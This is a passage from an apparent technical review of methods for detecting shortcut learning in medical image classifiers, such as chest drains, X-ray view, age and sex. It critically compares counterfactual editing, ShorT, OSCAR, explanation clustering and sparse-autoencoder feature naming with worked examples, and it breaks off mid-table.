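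TraCE also has the advantage that its generator can represent anything its classifier uses, because the classifier works only from the 100 numbers to which the encoder reduces each X-ray. An auditor of an existing hospital model would lack this advantage. Such a model works from the pixels and might use a thin drain that 100 numbers are too few to preserve.

### Measuring the effect of one named feature

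Suppose an auditor suspects that a pneumothorax model relies on drains, and has a generator that can erase them. Any edit may disturb the prediction a little, so the auditor also makes a control edit, in which the same generator redraws a patch of similar size elsewhere and leaves the drain in place. With invented probabilities for four X-rays that contain a drain, the results might be:

| X-ray | Original | Drain erased | Control edit |
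|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The score is the mean change after the edit minus the mean change after the control edit:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[f(x_i) - f(x_i^{\text{erased}})\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[f(x_i) - f(x_i^{\text{control}})\big]$$

Erasing the drain lowers the mean probability by 0.35 and the control edit lowers it by 0.03, so the score is 0.32. X-ray C hardly changes, perhaps because it shows the collapsed lung clearly. A simpler measure counts how many diagnoses change at a cut-off of 0.5. That count is two out of four, because X-ray A's probability stays above the cut-off despite a large fall.

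Thiagarajan and colleagues measured the effect of age in a similar way. They edited 500 normal X-rays to look abnormal, then added the changes that their generator associated with an age of 70. The predicted probability of disease rose by a further 0.09 on average. In the examples they show, adding the changes associated with a different sex had no clear effect, so the classifier was not reacting to just any additional edit.

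*Fast Diffusion* tested whether such measurements follow a known bias. Its image editor, FastDiME, uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images in small steps. It adds some noise to the X-ray and then removes it, while a detector trained to recognise drains steers each step towards an image without a drain. Halfway through, FastDiME starts restricting changes to areas where the edited image already differs clearly from the original.

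For each of three pairs of disease and feature, the experimenters built three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images had the feature. At 50%, the feature did not predict the label, so the model trained on that set can serve as a control. They tested every model on images with the same correlation as its training data, on balanced images, and on edited copies of the balanced images. FastDiME edited the copies by removing the feature where it was present and adding it where it was absent.

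| Disease and feature | Positives with the feature | AUROC, same correlation | AUROC, balanced | Mean absolute change after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
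| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

In all three cases, the predictions moved more when the training data were more biased. But they also moved by up to 0.12 in the control models, so an auditor who found a change of 0.10 in a single model could not tell whether it had learned the shortcut. One reason is that this measure ignores the direction of each change, so random changes add up instead of canceling out. For the rulers, the 75% model and the control look almost the same in the table, but they differ more clearly when direction is included. Adding a ruler raised the predicted probability of malignancy by 0.09 in the 75% model and by 0.03 in the control.

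The results for drains also depended on the direction of the edit. In the fully biased model, adding a drain raised the predicted probability of pneumothorax by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, probably because the generator often failed to remove the drain completely. In a separate check of image quality, removing drains changed the detector's confidence by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. An auditor who tested the model only by erasing drains might have cleared it, even though its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced data.

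### Keeping the artefact fixed

Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) reversed this procedure in *DeCoDEx*. They named an artefact for the generator to leave unchanged while flipping the prediction. Their classifiers detected pleural effusion on CheXpert X-rays, and the artefact was either a black dot in the centre of the image or the medical devices that appear on real X-rays. In each dataset, 90% of the images fitted the shortcut.

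They first let the generator flip the prediction in any way it could. It often did so by adding or removing the artefact, which happened in 74% of images with the dot dataset and 24% with the device dataset, according to a detector trained to recognise the artefact. The dot classifier, whose artefact was altered more often, also relied on it more when tested on real patients. It recognised 97% of effusions when the dot was present and 2% when it was absent, while the device classifier recognised 93% with the device and 75% without it.

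When the detector also guided the generator and penalised changes to the artefact, the artefact stayed unchanged in at least 98% of images. The edits still flipped the prediction in 89% of cases for devices and 100% for the dot. For devices, this suggests that the classifier also used signs of disease, and the example images show changes where fluid collects.

The result for the dot is puzzling because that classifier almost never recognised an effusion without a dot. The generator may have found changes that influence the classifier but don't look much like ordinary disease. Fathi and colleagues note that their edits cause small changes all over the image. But adding 200 of these images to the training data raised the classifier's accuracy on healthy patients with a dot from 8% to 53%, so the images must have contained some useful information about effusions.

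### An audit at ten levels of bias

The most detailed test of a named feature concerns the X-ray view, which affects the whole image. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the beam passes from back to front and the patient usually stands. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, the beam passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to leave the bed.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, selected patients from ChestX-ray14 so that effusions came increasingly from PA images. This reverses the pattern they would expect in a hospital, where patients with severe effusions are more likely to have AP images. There were ten levels of bias, numbered from 0.50 to 0.95. The last column below shows how often the rule "PA means effusion" would be right for the training images:

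| Bias level | Training images | AP images with effusion | PA images with effusion | View rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4,945 | 9.9% | 17.9% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 5,501 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 5,904 | 0.6% | 81.0% | 97% |

At each level, they trained an effusion classifier five times, holding out different patients each time. A generator then redrew every test image in the opposite view. In a separate evaluation, the generator produced the requested view in more than 99% of cases. For the random control, they mirrored the original X-ray, shifted it slightly or altered its colours, all of which leave the view unchanged.

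Swapping the view changed the effusion prediction for 11% of images at the lowest level of bias and 47% at the highest. The rank correlation between bias and change rate was 0.94, where 1 would mean the rate rose at every step. The rate for the random control stayed flat, so the more biased classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to any disturbance.

The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten levels. A developer with a single model and an AUROC in this range would have no reason to suspect that it relied on the view. A companion experiment on reducing the bias shows more clearly that AUROC can miss this reliance. At level 0.95, the ordinary classifiers had an AUROC of 0.70 on real images, and swapping the view changed 59% of their predictions. Classifiers trained with additional view-swapped images had almost the same AUROC, 0.71, but the swap changed only 12%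 of their predictions.

Testing each view separately did not reveal the difference either. The gap in AUROC between AP and PA images was about 0.08 for the ordinary classifiers at both the lowest and the highest level of bias. All the images in such a test have the same view, so the shortcut pushes their scores in the same direction and hardly affects their order.

The figures reported by Xing and colleagues do not quite fit their conclusion that accuracy measures miss the shortcut when the test data share the bias of the training data. If the test images at the highest bias level had the same bias as the training images, predicting from the view alone would give an AUROC of about 0.96, well above anything the classifiers achieved. Either the test images were less biased than the training images, or the classifiers did not use the view as fully as they could have. In the companion experiment,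 the ordinary classifiers' AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.70 as the bias increased, which gives some warning to a developer who can compare several models.

The change rate of any one model is also a rough measure. Classifiers trained at the same level of bias had change rates of 59% in the companion experiment and 47% in the main audit. The standard deviation across the five rounds of training behind the 59% was 20 percentage points. Even at the lowest level of bias, effusions were nearly twice as common in PA images, so some of the 11% may be real reliance on the view.

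### When the generator changes more than the named feature

A generator also learns from hospital images, so it can learn the same associations as the classifier. If most patients with drains in its training data have a collapsed lung, the generator may also make the lung look healthier when it erases a drain. A classifier that ignores drains would then correctly lower its score, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it relies on them.

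*Fast Diffusion* acknowledges this risk and describes two precautions. To guide the edits, the experimenters used a detector trained only on images of patients with the disease, so it could not treat a healthy lung as a sign that there was no drain. They also restricted the edits to a small area. This helps when a pacemaker lies away from the signs of disease, but less so when a drain runs through the air pocket.

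Xing and colleagues measured the problem in a version of their generator. Separate classifiers found the original effusion status in 73% of images after the generator changed the view, 81% after it changed the sex and 83% after it changed the age. Some of the mismatches come from classifier errors rather than damage to the image. The classifiers were also trained separately for each view, so changing the view changed which classifier assessed the image. Still, some of the changed predictions in the audit probably reflect altered effusions.

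Such damage can explain a constant background rate more easily than a rise from 11% to 47%. The same generator made the edits at every level of bias, so if it had only been altering effusions, the less biased classifiers should have changed their predictions about as often. Comparing models therefore gives much better evidence than the rate for any single model. An auditor can make the same comparison by applying the edits to a control model, if there are suitable data to train one.

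A related objection is that the classifier may react to traces of the edit, such as slight blurring. The audit's random control does not address this, because it mirrors or shifts the X-ray without using the generator. A better control would pass the X-ray through the generator without changing the view. Xing and colleagues made such copies to measure how faithfully the generator reproduces an image, but did not use them as a control.

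Editing can also leave traces of the original feature. Xing and colleagues' generator is meant to separate the view from the other information in an image, so that it can change the view and keep the rest. In one version, a simple classifier could still identify the view from the other information with an AUROC of 0.97. If part of the old view survives the edit, the prediction will change less than it should, and the audit will understate how much the model relies on the view.

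The check is circular when developers use the same generator to correct a model and to test the correction. The model may have learned only to ignore that generator's edits, and a real change of view would still affect it. To avoid this, Xing and colleagues used one version of their generator to make additional training images and another for the audit. This is a sensible precaution, but the two versions have closely related designs and may share some faults.

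Checking the edits raises the same difficulty, because the result depends on which classifier is used. When Xing and colleagues checked the same images with six independent classifiers, the generator's measured success rate at adding or removing an effusion ranged from 32% to 47%. The ranking of generators hardly changed between classifiers, so such checks are better for choosing a generator than for measuring how well it works.

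The quality of the edits also depends heavily on the feature. Xing and colleagues' generator changed the view almost every time, but on X-rays from a Brazilian hospital it successfully added or removed medical devices in only 73% of cases. FastDiME also failed to remove drains completely. These results suggest that editing, unlike heatmaps, works better for a feature that affects the whole image than for a thin tube.

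### Finding a feature that nobody has named

An auditor has to suspect a named feature before editing it. The auditor could then collect real conflicting cases instead of using a generator, but such cases can be very rare. At the highest level of bias in Xing and colleagues' audit, the training set contained only 31 AP images with an effusion. Conflicting cases also need a reliable diagnosis, whereas an auditor can edit images from a new hospital and record how the prediction changes without knowing who has the disease.

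Researchers can also use the image generator to find the features. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues did this with a method called StylEx in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). They trained an image generator to preserve whatever affects a classifier's output. They then adjusted the generator's internal settings one at a time and selected those that most often moved the prediction by more than 0.15. For each selected setting, a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists looked at images with more or less of the feature and discussed what it might be.

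The panel identified several probable shortcuts that nobody had planted. One was eyeliner, which few checklists would include. Thicker eyeliner in photographs of the eye raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, a condition common in women of reproductive age. On chest X-rays, a classifier's score for abnormality depended on the image's brightness. The panel suspected that this reflected the difference between AP and PA images, because hospitals often take AP images of sicker patients and AP exposures vary more. An auditor could test this by editing the view directly, as Xing and colleagues did.

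StylEx still needs people to interpret the changes it makes to an image. Lang and colleagues report that the experts could not always describe or explain a change, even when it was clearly visible. The researchers present the experts' interpretations as hypotheses for further study, since the method cannot establish why a feature accompanies a disease. They also had not planted any shortcuts, so they could not count the ones that StylEx missed.

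## The case for comparing patterns across a whole dataset

The panel that studied StylEx's edits could see the eyeliner and the brightness change. A patient's age and sex are much less visible, so an explanation of one patient's image may look normal even if the model relies on either. Explanations of single images are also noisy, as Arun and colleagues found when they compared the maps of two similar networks.

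Some researchers therefore look for evidence by comparing models across many images. Suppose a model for detecting pleural effusion relies on sex. Across a thousand X-rays, it should tend to use the same regions as a model trained to recognise sex, and do so more than an effusion model trained on balanced data does. Another approach is to train several models that contain different amounts of information about an attribute such as sex, and see whether their errors differ too.

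### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, introduced a test of this kind called ShorT. They concentrated on age because it is a difficult case. Many diseases are more common in older people, so a model that uses age is not necessarily at fault. They define a shortcut more narrowly than usual, counting age as one only if using it makes the model's performance less even across ages without considerably improving its accuracy.

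Researchers trained networks to detect effusion on ChestX-ray14, then froze each network and trained a linear model to predict age from its last layer of activations. The average error was 11.9 years. Guessing the mean age for everyone would give an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion networks therefore contained some information about age, although nobody had trained them to predict it.

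To measure how uneven the errors were, Brown and colleagues fitted one curve for how the chance of detecting an effusion changes with age and another for how the chance of a false positive changes. Their measure, called separation, is the average size of the two slopes:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\beta_{\text{true positive}}| + |\beta_{\text{false positive}}|\big)$$

If neither rate changes with age, $s$ is 0. Over $\Delta a$ years, performance changes by a factor of roughly $e^{s\Delta a}$, so a separation of 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade.

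Brown and colleagues then gave the network a second output that predicts age from the same internal features. During training, errors in the age predictions produce corrections that pass back through the network. Multiplying these corrections by a positive number makes the features more informative about age, and multiplying them by a negative number makes age harder to predict. A multiplier of zero gives an ordinary effusion model. They trained 125 models, using 25 multipliers and five random starting points for each.

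If an age shortcut causes the uneven performance, models that encode age less should perform more evenly. If the encoding is incidental, weakening it should make no consistent difference. ShorT tests this with the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the separation, which measures how uneven the performance is. A shortcut produces a negative correlation, because a larger error means the model contains less information about age.

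To check the test, the researchers resampled the training data to make age a shortcut for detecting effusion. In the original data, patients with an effusion were 51.3 years old on average and those without were 48.2. For the biased training set, they removed images at random but were more likely to remove those of older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one. They aimed for a gap in average age of about 10 years and got 11.2. For the balanced set, they removed images until the two age distributions roughly matched. Both sets still contained older and younger patients in each class.

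| Training set | Age gap between classes | Mean AUROC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | Close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The correlation grew stronger as the planted gap widened and disappeared in the balanced set, as it should if the test works. The AUROC did not reveal the bias, since it was highest for the biased set.

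Brown and colleagues also compared models that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Those trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, or a change of 1.6% per decade. Those trained on biased data averaged 0.0384, or 47% per decade. Auditors commonly check whether a model's activations reveal the patient's age or sex, but this result shows that such a check doesn't establish whether the model uses the information.

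ShorT also detected a shortcut that nobody had introduced on purpose. Among models that detected enlarged hearts on CheXpert, those that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between Black and white patients. Some models in the family had smaller differences than the original model and an equally good AUROC.

A test for shortcuts should also be able to identify models that don't rely on them. Brown and colleagues applied theirs to a model for skin conditions, in which patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model's performance on acne was very uneven, with a separation between 0.058 and 0.076, but this unevenness was not significantly correlated with age encoding. They concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and suggested alternatives such as a condition looking different in different patients. However,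 a weak shortcut remains possible, because the correlation for acne was −0.177, close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

ShorT tests a way of training a model, so an auditor who receives only a finished network cannot use it. The correlation shows how consistently performance changes with the encoding of age, but it does not show how large the change is or where in the image the information about age lies.

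### Comparing three models region by region

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, published in December 2025, introduces OSCAR, a method for locating shortcuts in images. OSCAR summarises the heatmaps of a whole test set and compares them across three models: the audited model, a control model, and an attribute model trained on the control model's training images to predict an attribute such as sex.

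OSCAR produces a heatmap for each model on each test image, usually with Grad-CAM, and divides the image into regions. The regions can be grid squares, patches that follow the edges in the image, or parts of an anatomical atlas. OSCAR averages the heatmap within each region and ranks the regions, with 1 as the most important. A model's profile is the list of each region's median rank across the test set. Ranking removes differences in scale between heatmaps, and the median reduces the influence of unusual images.

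Comparing the profiles of the audited model and the attribute model directly would be misleading. Both might rank the centre of the chest highly simply because Grad-CAM tends to highlight it in any chest X-ray. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the control model's profile can explain. It fits a straight line that predicts the audited model's ranks from the control model's ranks and keeps the differences between the actual and predicted ranks, called residuals. It does the same for the attribute model. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals:

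$$\rho_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{\sum_r e^A_r\, e^B_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r (e^A_r)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_r (e^B_r)^2}}$$

where $e^A_r$ is the residual of the audited model for region $r$, $e^B_r$ is that of the attribute model, and $C$ stands for the control model. A value near 1 means that the audited model departs from the control model in the same direction as the attribute model does.

The following invented example has an effusion model under audit, sex as the attribute and only five regions:

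| Region | Control rank | Audited rank | Sex model rank | Audited residual | Sex model residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right lung base | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Left lung base | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Upper lungs | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Breast shadow | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2.2 | −1.5 | 3.3 |
| Shoulders | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The products add up to 8.0. The squared residuals add up to 9.6 for the audited model and 7.5 for the sex model, so the partial correlation is $8.0/\sqrt{9.6 \times 7.5} = 0.94$. The ordinary correlation between the two models' ranks is only 0.70.

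OSCAR also rescales the products and maps them to show how much each region contributes to the agreement. The breast shadow contributes a lot because the audited model and the sex model both rank it higher than the control model's ranks would predict. But the upper lungs contribute even more, even though both models rank them last. An area can therefore be bright on an OSCAR map when the audited model hardly uses it.

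The partial correlation also doesn't reflect how far the audited model departs from the control model. If the audited model ranked the regions exactly as the control model does, except for swapping the upper lungs and the breast shadow, the partial correlation would still be 0.93. A high value is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but an auditor needs another measure, such as worst-group accuracy, to find out how much harm the shortcut does.

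### Sex as a shortcut for effusion and Alzheimer's disease

The chest X-ray experiment used images from CheXpert. The audited model's training set had 4,975 images of women with an effusion and 4,975 of men without one, but only 25 of women without an effusion and 25 of men with one. The control model's training set had 2,500 images in each group. The audited model had a serious fault to detect, since its worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set was about 26% with a ResNet50 network and 35% with an InceptionV3 network.

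The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for ResNet50, depending on how the experimenters divided the images, and between 0.76 and 0.80 for InceptionV3. As they increased the number of conflicting cases in steps from 25 to 2,000 per group, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell towards zero. This decline is better evidence than any single high value because it shows that the measure follows the strength of the planted shortcut.

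The control model was essential to this result. The ordinary correlation between the profiles of the audited model and the sex model hardly changed as the experimenters added conflicting cases, so comparing those two models alone would not have revealed the difference.

The experiment also supports the distinction between encoding information and using it. A linear model predicted sex from the activations of the most biased ResNet50 with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.91 for the control model. The two networks encoded almost the same amount of information about sex, but their worst-group accuracy was very different.

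The brain MRI experiment used scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large study of ageing and dementia. The audited model was trained on 859 scans of healthy women and 459 of men with Alzheimer's disease. The conflicting groups had 21 scans from four healthy men and eight scans from two women with the disease. The partial correlation was 0.89 when the brain was divided into the 95 regions of a standard atlas.

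This result is less secure than the chest X-ray result. There were too few suitable patients to build a perfectly balanced control set of the same size. The sex model classified 79% of the test scans correctly, compared with 92% for the ResNet50 that recognised sex on X-rays, so its profile is a rougher guide to where information about sex lies. The gap in worst-group accuracy between the audited model and the control model was also smaller.

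The significance test probably makes the correlations look more certain than they are. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often chance produces an equally strong correlation, which treats the regions as independent. But neighbouring regions of a Grad-CAM map are closely related, because the last layer of a ResNet50 produces a grid of only 7 by 7 values for images of the size used here, and the experimenters stretched these 49 values over at least 64 regions. Repeating the analysis on resampled test images gives a range for the correlation but doesn't solve this problem.

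The maps of the effusion model show contributions spread across the whole X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* suggests that the shadow of breast tissue may be part of the reason, but notes that the network may not work in a way that matches this explanation. The experimenters also tested whether the maps could help correct a model by reducing the influence of regions linked to the shortcut and increasing that of regions linked to the task. In a comparable experiment on photographs of faces, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet50 from 21% to 75%. On X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% for InceptionV3. OSCAR can therefore indicate that an X-ray model relies on sex, but there is little evidence that it finds the pixels responsible.

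### Sorting the images into groups

A median over the whole test set can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends OSCAR to deal with this. The extended method calculates the partial correlation for each image separately and keeps two maps. The shortcut map shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model after allowing for the control model. The task map shows where the audited model agrees with the control model after allowing for the attribute model. An algorithm then sorts the images into groups with similar pairs of maps, for example eight groups. An image can belong partly to several groups.

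In the CheXpert experiment, 90% of the training images fitted a planted link between sex and effusion. The groups' shortcut maps were strongest around the breast shadow or in lower areas outside the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. The ten most typical images were all of women in some groups and all of men in others. An auditor gets a map and a set of example X-rays for each group, which are easier to inspect than one diffuse map for all the images.

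The groups also helped to locate errors. Achara and colleagues measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained much more than 20% of the errors, the share expected from random selection. But random selection is a weak baseline, because the method already requires each patient's sex, and measuring error rates requires the diagnosis. With both, an auditor could look at the conflicting cases directly.

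Covering parts of the image gave a stricter test. If the maps are right, covering the shortcut regions should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst patient groups, and covering the task regions should make the model less accurate. In each case, the experimenters covered an eighth of the X-ray. They chose the regions from the group maps:

| Network and area covered | Change in accuracy gap | Change in overall accuracy |
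|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, shortcut regions | −5.9 points | +0.5 points |
| ResNet50, task regions | +5.4 points | −4.0 points |
| ResNet50, random regions | −5.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Vision transformer, shortcut regions | −7.3 points | +1.1 points |
| Vision transformer, task regions | +21.4 points | −11.3 points |
| Vision transformer, random regions | +23.2 points | −6.5 points |

The results fit the maps well for the vision transformer. But for the ResNet50, covering random regions narrowed the gap almost as much as covering the supposed shortcut, so the test gives little reason to trust the location the maps indicated. When Achara and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations instead, the gap narrowed by 12.8 points for the vision transformer and only 0.1 for the ResNet50.

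The method also worked less well for lymph-node tissue, where the planted shortcut was the hospital that supplied the slide. Covering the supposed shortcut regions widened the gap for both networks. Differences in staining and scanners affect the whole slide, so covering a few regions cannot remove them. Achara and colleagues also warn that their maps include regions that both models rank lower than expected, as with the upper lungs in the invented example. They advise against treating the maps as proof of what caused a prediction.

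### Finding images with unusual explanations

ShorT and OSCAR can only test an attribute that the auditor names in advance. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* describes a framework that can start without a named attribute. It uses relevance propagation to compute a heatmap for every image in one class, measures how much each pair of heatmaps differs, and groups similar ones. Images with an artefact may form a separate cluster because the model reached the right answer for them in a different way. A person then looks at the cluster and decides whether the difference is a fault.

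Clustering the heatmaps works best when an artefact stays in one place. In a melanoma model, it revealed a black circle that the experimenters had added to imitate the view through a microscope. Rulers beside skin lesions appear at many positions and angles, and their heatmaps did not form a cluster. Images with rulers did cluster together when the experimenters grouped images by how important each of the model's internal features was, regardless of where the feature appeared.

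The approach also detected brightness, a shortcut with no specific location in the image. The experimenters brightened some of the CheXpert images that showed enlarged hearts and trained a ResNet50 on the resulting dataset. Its accuracy was 81% on unaltered test images but 44% on a test set with brightened images from every class, which confirms that it relied on brightness. Clustering the images by their explanations revealed the brightened ones. However, when they clustered the model's internal features to look for unusual ones, brightness did not stand out clearly.

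Once an auditor has a few images with the artefact, the framework can find more. It uses them to calculate a concept direction $h$, as TCAV does, and gives every other image $x$ the score

$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of activations in one layer. The auditor checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, recalculates the direction and repeats the process. For pacemakers on chest X-rays, the highest-scoring images without a pacemaker label turned out to show pacemakers that the original labelling had missed. This could reduce the work of producing the feature labels that other tests need. The choice of layer matters, because directions from early layers failed to detect pacemakers.

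Searching for outliers can miss a shortcut that dominates the model. If nearly every image in a class contains the artefact, relying on it is the model's normal behaviour, and the few images without it may look unusual instead. An artificial timestamp on images of the digestive tract, for example, did not clearly stand out as an outlier. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* recommends also looking at the model's typical strategies in such cases. An unusual explanation may also reflect a rare but valid sign of disease, so a medical expert has to review the clusters.

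The framework detected all the artefacts considered, though not with every method. This result is encouraging, but the test was not blind, since the researchers knew which artefacts were present and could try several methods until one revealed them.

### Naming the features inside a model

Another way to search without a named suspect is to list the features inside the model and ask which of them have nothing to do with the disease. Single units of a network are a poor basis for such a list, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rebuilding the network's activations from a much larger set of features:

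$$z \approx \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations for one image patch, $d_j$ is the activation pattern for feature $j$, and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature in the patch. Nearly all the strengths are zero. If a feature is active only on patches that show a tube, a person looking at those patches can name the feature.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026) applies this to pneumothorax and chest drains. The training set had 576 X-rays with a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither. The experimenters used an existing chest X-ray network, without changing it, to turn each image into 768 numbers, and trained a linear classifier to make the diagnosis from them. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when trained on balanced data.

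The sparse autoencoder had 12,288 features, with 64 active in each patch. The experimenters kept the 120 features that best separated the training images with a pneumothorax from those without. For each feature, they showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays on which the feature was most active, without the drain labels. Claude described the feature in a short phrase and scored how likely it was to be a shortcut.

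The experimenters tried two prompts. In the first, they told the language model that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain and asked for features that detect tubes, drains, catheters or lines. The language model gave 24 features a score of at least 8 out of 10. In the second, they asked for any cue that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax. This prompt didn't mention drains, but its examples included medical devices, image borders and text. With this prompt, 38 features scored at least 8, including 18 of the 24 from the first prompt. Besides drains, the language model identified heart monitor leads, text printed on the X-ray and the edges of the image.

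To check whether these features captured the drain, the experimenters used them to sort another set of X-rays into those likely and unlikely to show the suspected shortcut. From the difference between the two groups, they calculated eight directions in the space of 768 numbers. They also used real drain labels to calculate the direction that best represents a drain. The eight directions contained almost all of the drain direction, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap and eight random directions would score about 0.1. When they trained the classifier with a penalty for depending on the eight directions, some versions matched or exceeded the worst-group accuracy of balanced training.

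This is strong evidence that the search recovered the planted shortcut, but drain labels still helped in two ways. The further set of X-rays contained 150 images from each of the four groups, which required knowing which patients had drains. The experimenters also needed drain labels to choose each method's settings, because they did so by worst-group accuracy on validation images. An auditor without any drain labels would have to work with a collection in which drains and pneumothorax tend to occur together, which would probably make the two harder to separate.

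The accuracy figures are also rough. The test set had 25 patients in each group, so the difference between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. Balanced training itself produced a weak classifier, so it sets a low standard for comparison.

The features come from the unchanged network, and the experimenters selected them because they correlated with the label in the training data. A classifier could therefore use any feature on the list, but it may not. The extra features found with the broader prompt may be false alarms. The two prompts led to similar improvements in the classifier, so there is no sign that the monitor leads or image borders mattered much.

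The search also depends on the language model describing the features correctly. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested this for CT and MRI scans in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. One copy of a language model described a feature from its most typical images, and another copy had to pick that description out of five. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 features from one image network and 70 of 100 from another, against 20 expected by chance. The test used the features with the most consistent content, and the scans showed normal anatomy, so the success rate for an obscure artefact in sick patients could be lower.

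Wesp and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about anatomy. Some of these autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations about as accurately as others did for the trained networks. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder's features mean anything.

### The cost of labels and control models

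ShorT and both versions of OSCAR need a label for the attribute for every patient they use. Hospitals usually record age and sex, but often not the presence of a drain or the type of scanner. Searching through internal features and clustering explanations can begin without such labels, but an expert or a language model then has to review the candidates these methods produce.

A control model also needs a training set with enough conflicting cases. For effusion and sex, the control model in the December 2025 experiment used 5,000 of them. An auditor with even a small fraction of that number could test the audited model on them directly. If the dataset contains no conflicting cases, the auditor cannot build a balanced control set from it. OSCAR is therefore most useful to somebody who already has balanced data and wants to know where the shortcut lies, but the X-ray experiments support its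 answer about location least.

Combining many methods does not remove these drawbacks, and it can add false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and tests 12 of them on artificial activations with a known difference between two groups of patients. Three methods gave a false alarm on every dataset without a shortcut. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms. But only five methods detected a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups, so the same rule would have missed it.

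Cajas and colleagues then applied 13 methods to seven image networks on CheXpert. Six to eight of the methods flagged sex as a shortcut, or three to five of the ten left after excluding the three unreliable ones. Most of these methods test whether the activations contain information about sex, but as Brown and colleagues pointed out, a network can encode an attribute that its predictions do not depend on. Within every network, each method also gave the same result for age and race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the cut-offs that turn each method's result into a yes or no, rather than to the patients.

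## Does a highlighted artefact show that the model relies on it?

Control models are expensive, so an auditor may prefer to look at one model's heatmaps and treat a highlighted chest drain as a sign that the model relies on drains. But the highlight is good evidence only if the drain would not also stand out on the heatmap of a model that ignores drains. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If $R$ means that the model relies on the drain and $H$ means that the heatmap highlights it, then

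$$\frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(\text{not } R \mid H)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(H \mid \text{not } R)}$$

Suppose an auditor initially sees an even chance that the model relies on drains, and the method highlights the drain in 90% of models that do. If it also highlights the drain in 10% of models that ignore it, a highlight raises the probability of reliance to 90%. If it highlights the drain in 80% of models that ignore it, the probability rises only to 53%. An experiment that uses only biased models cannot distinguish these two cases.

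### One watermark and three training sets

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured what such experiments leave out. They started from a well-known case in which layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in a horse-versus-car classification task. The watermark was more common in one class, and researchers took the highlight as a sign that the method had revealed a shortcut.

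Clark and colleagues used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and a pale, translucent logo with a line of text. In the biased training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each had it, and in the last set none did. For each set, they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The average AUROCs were:

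| Training set | Tested on biased data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
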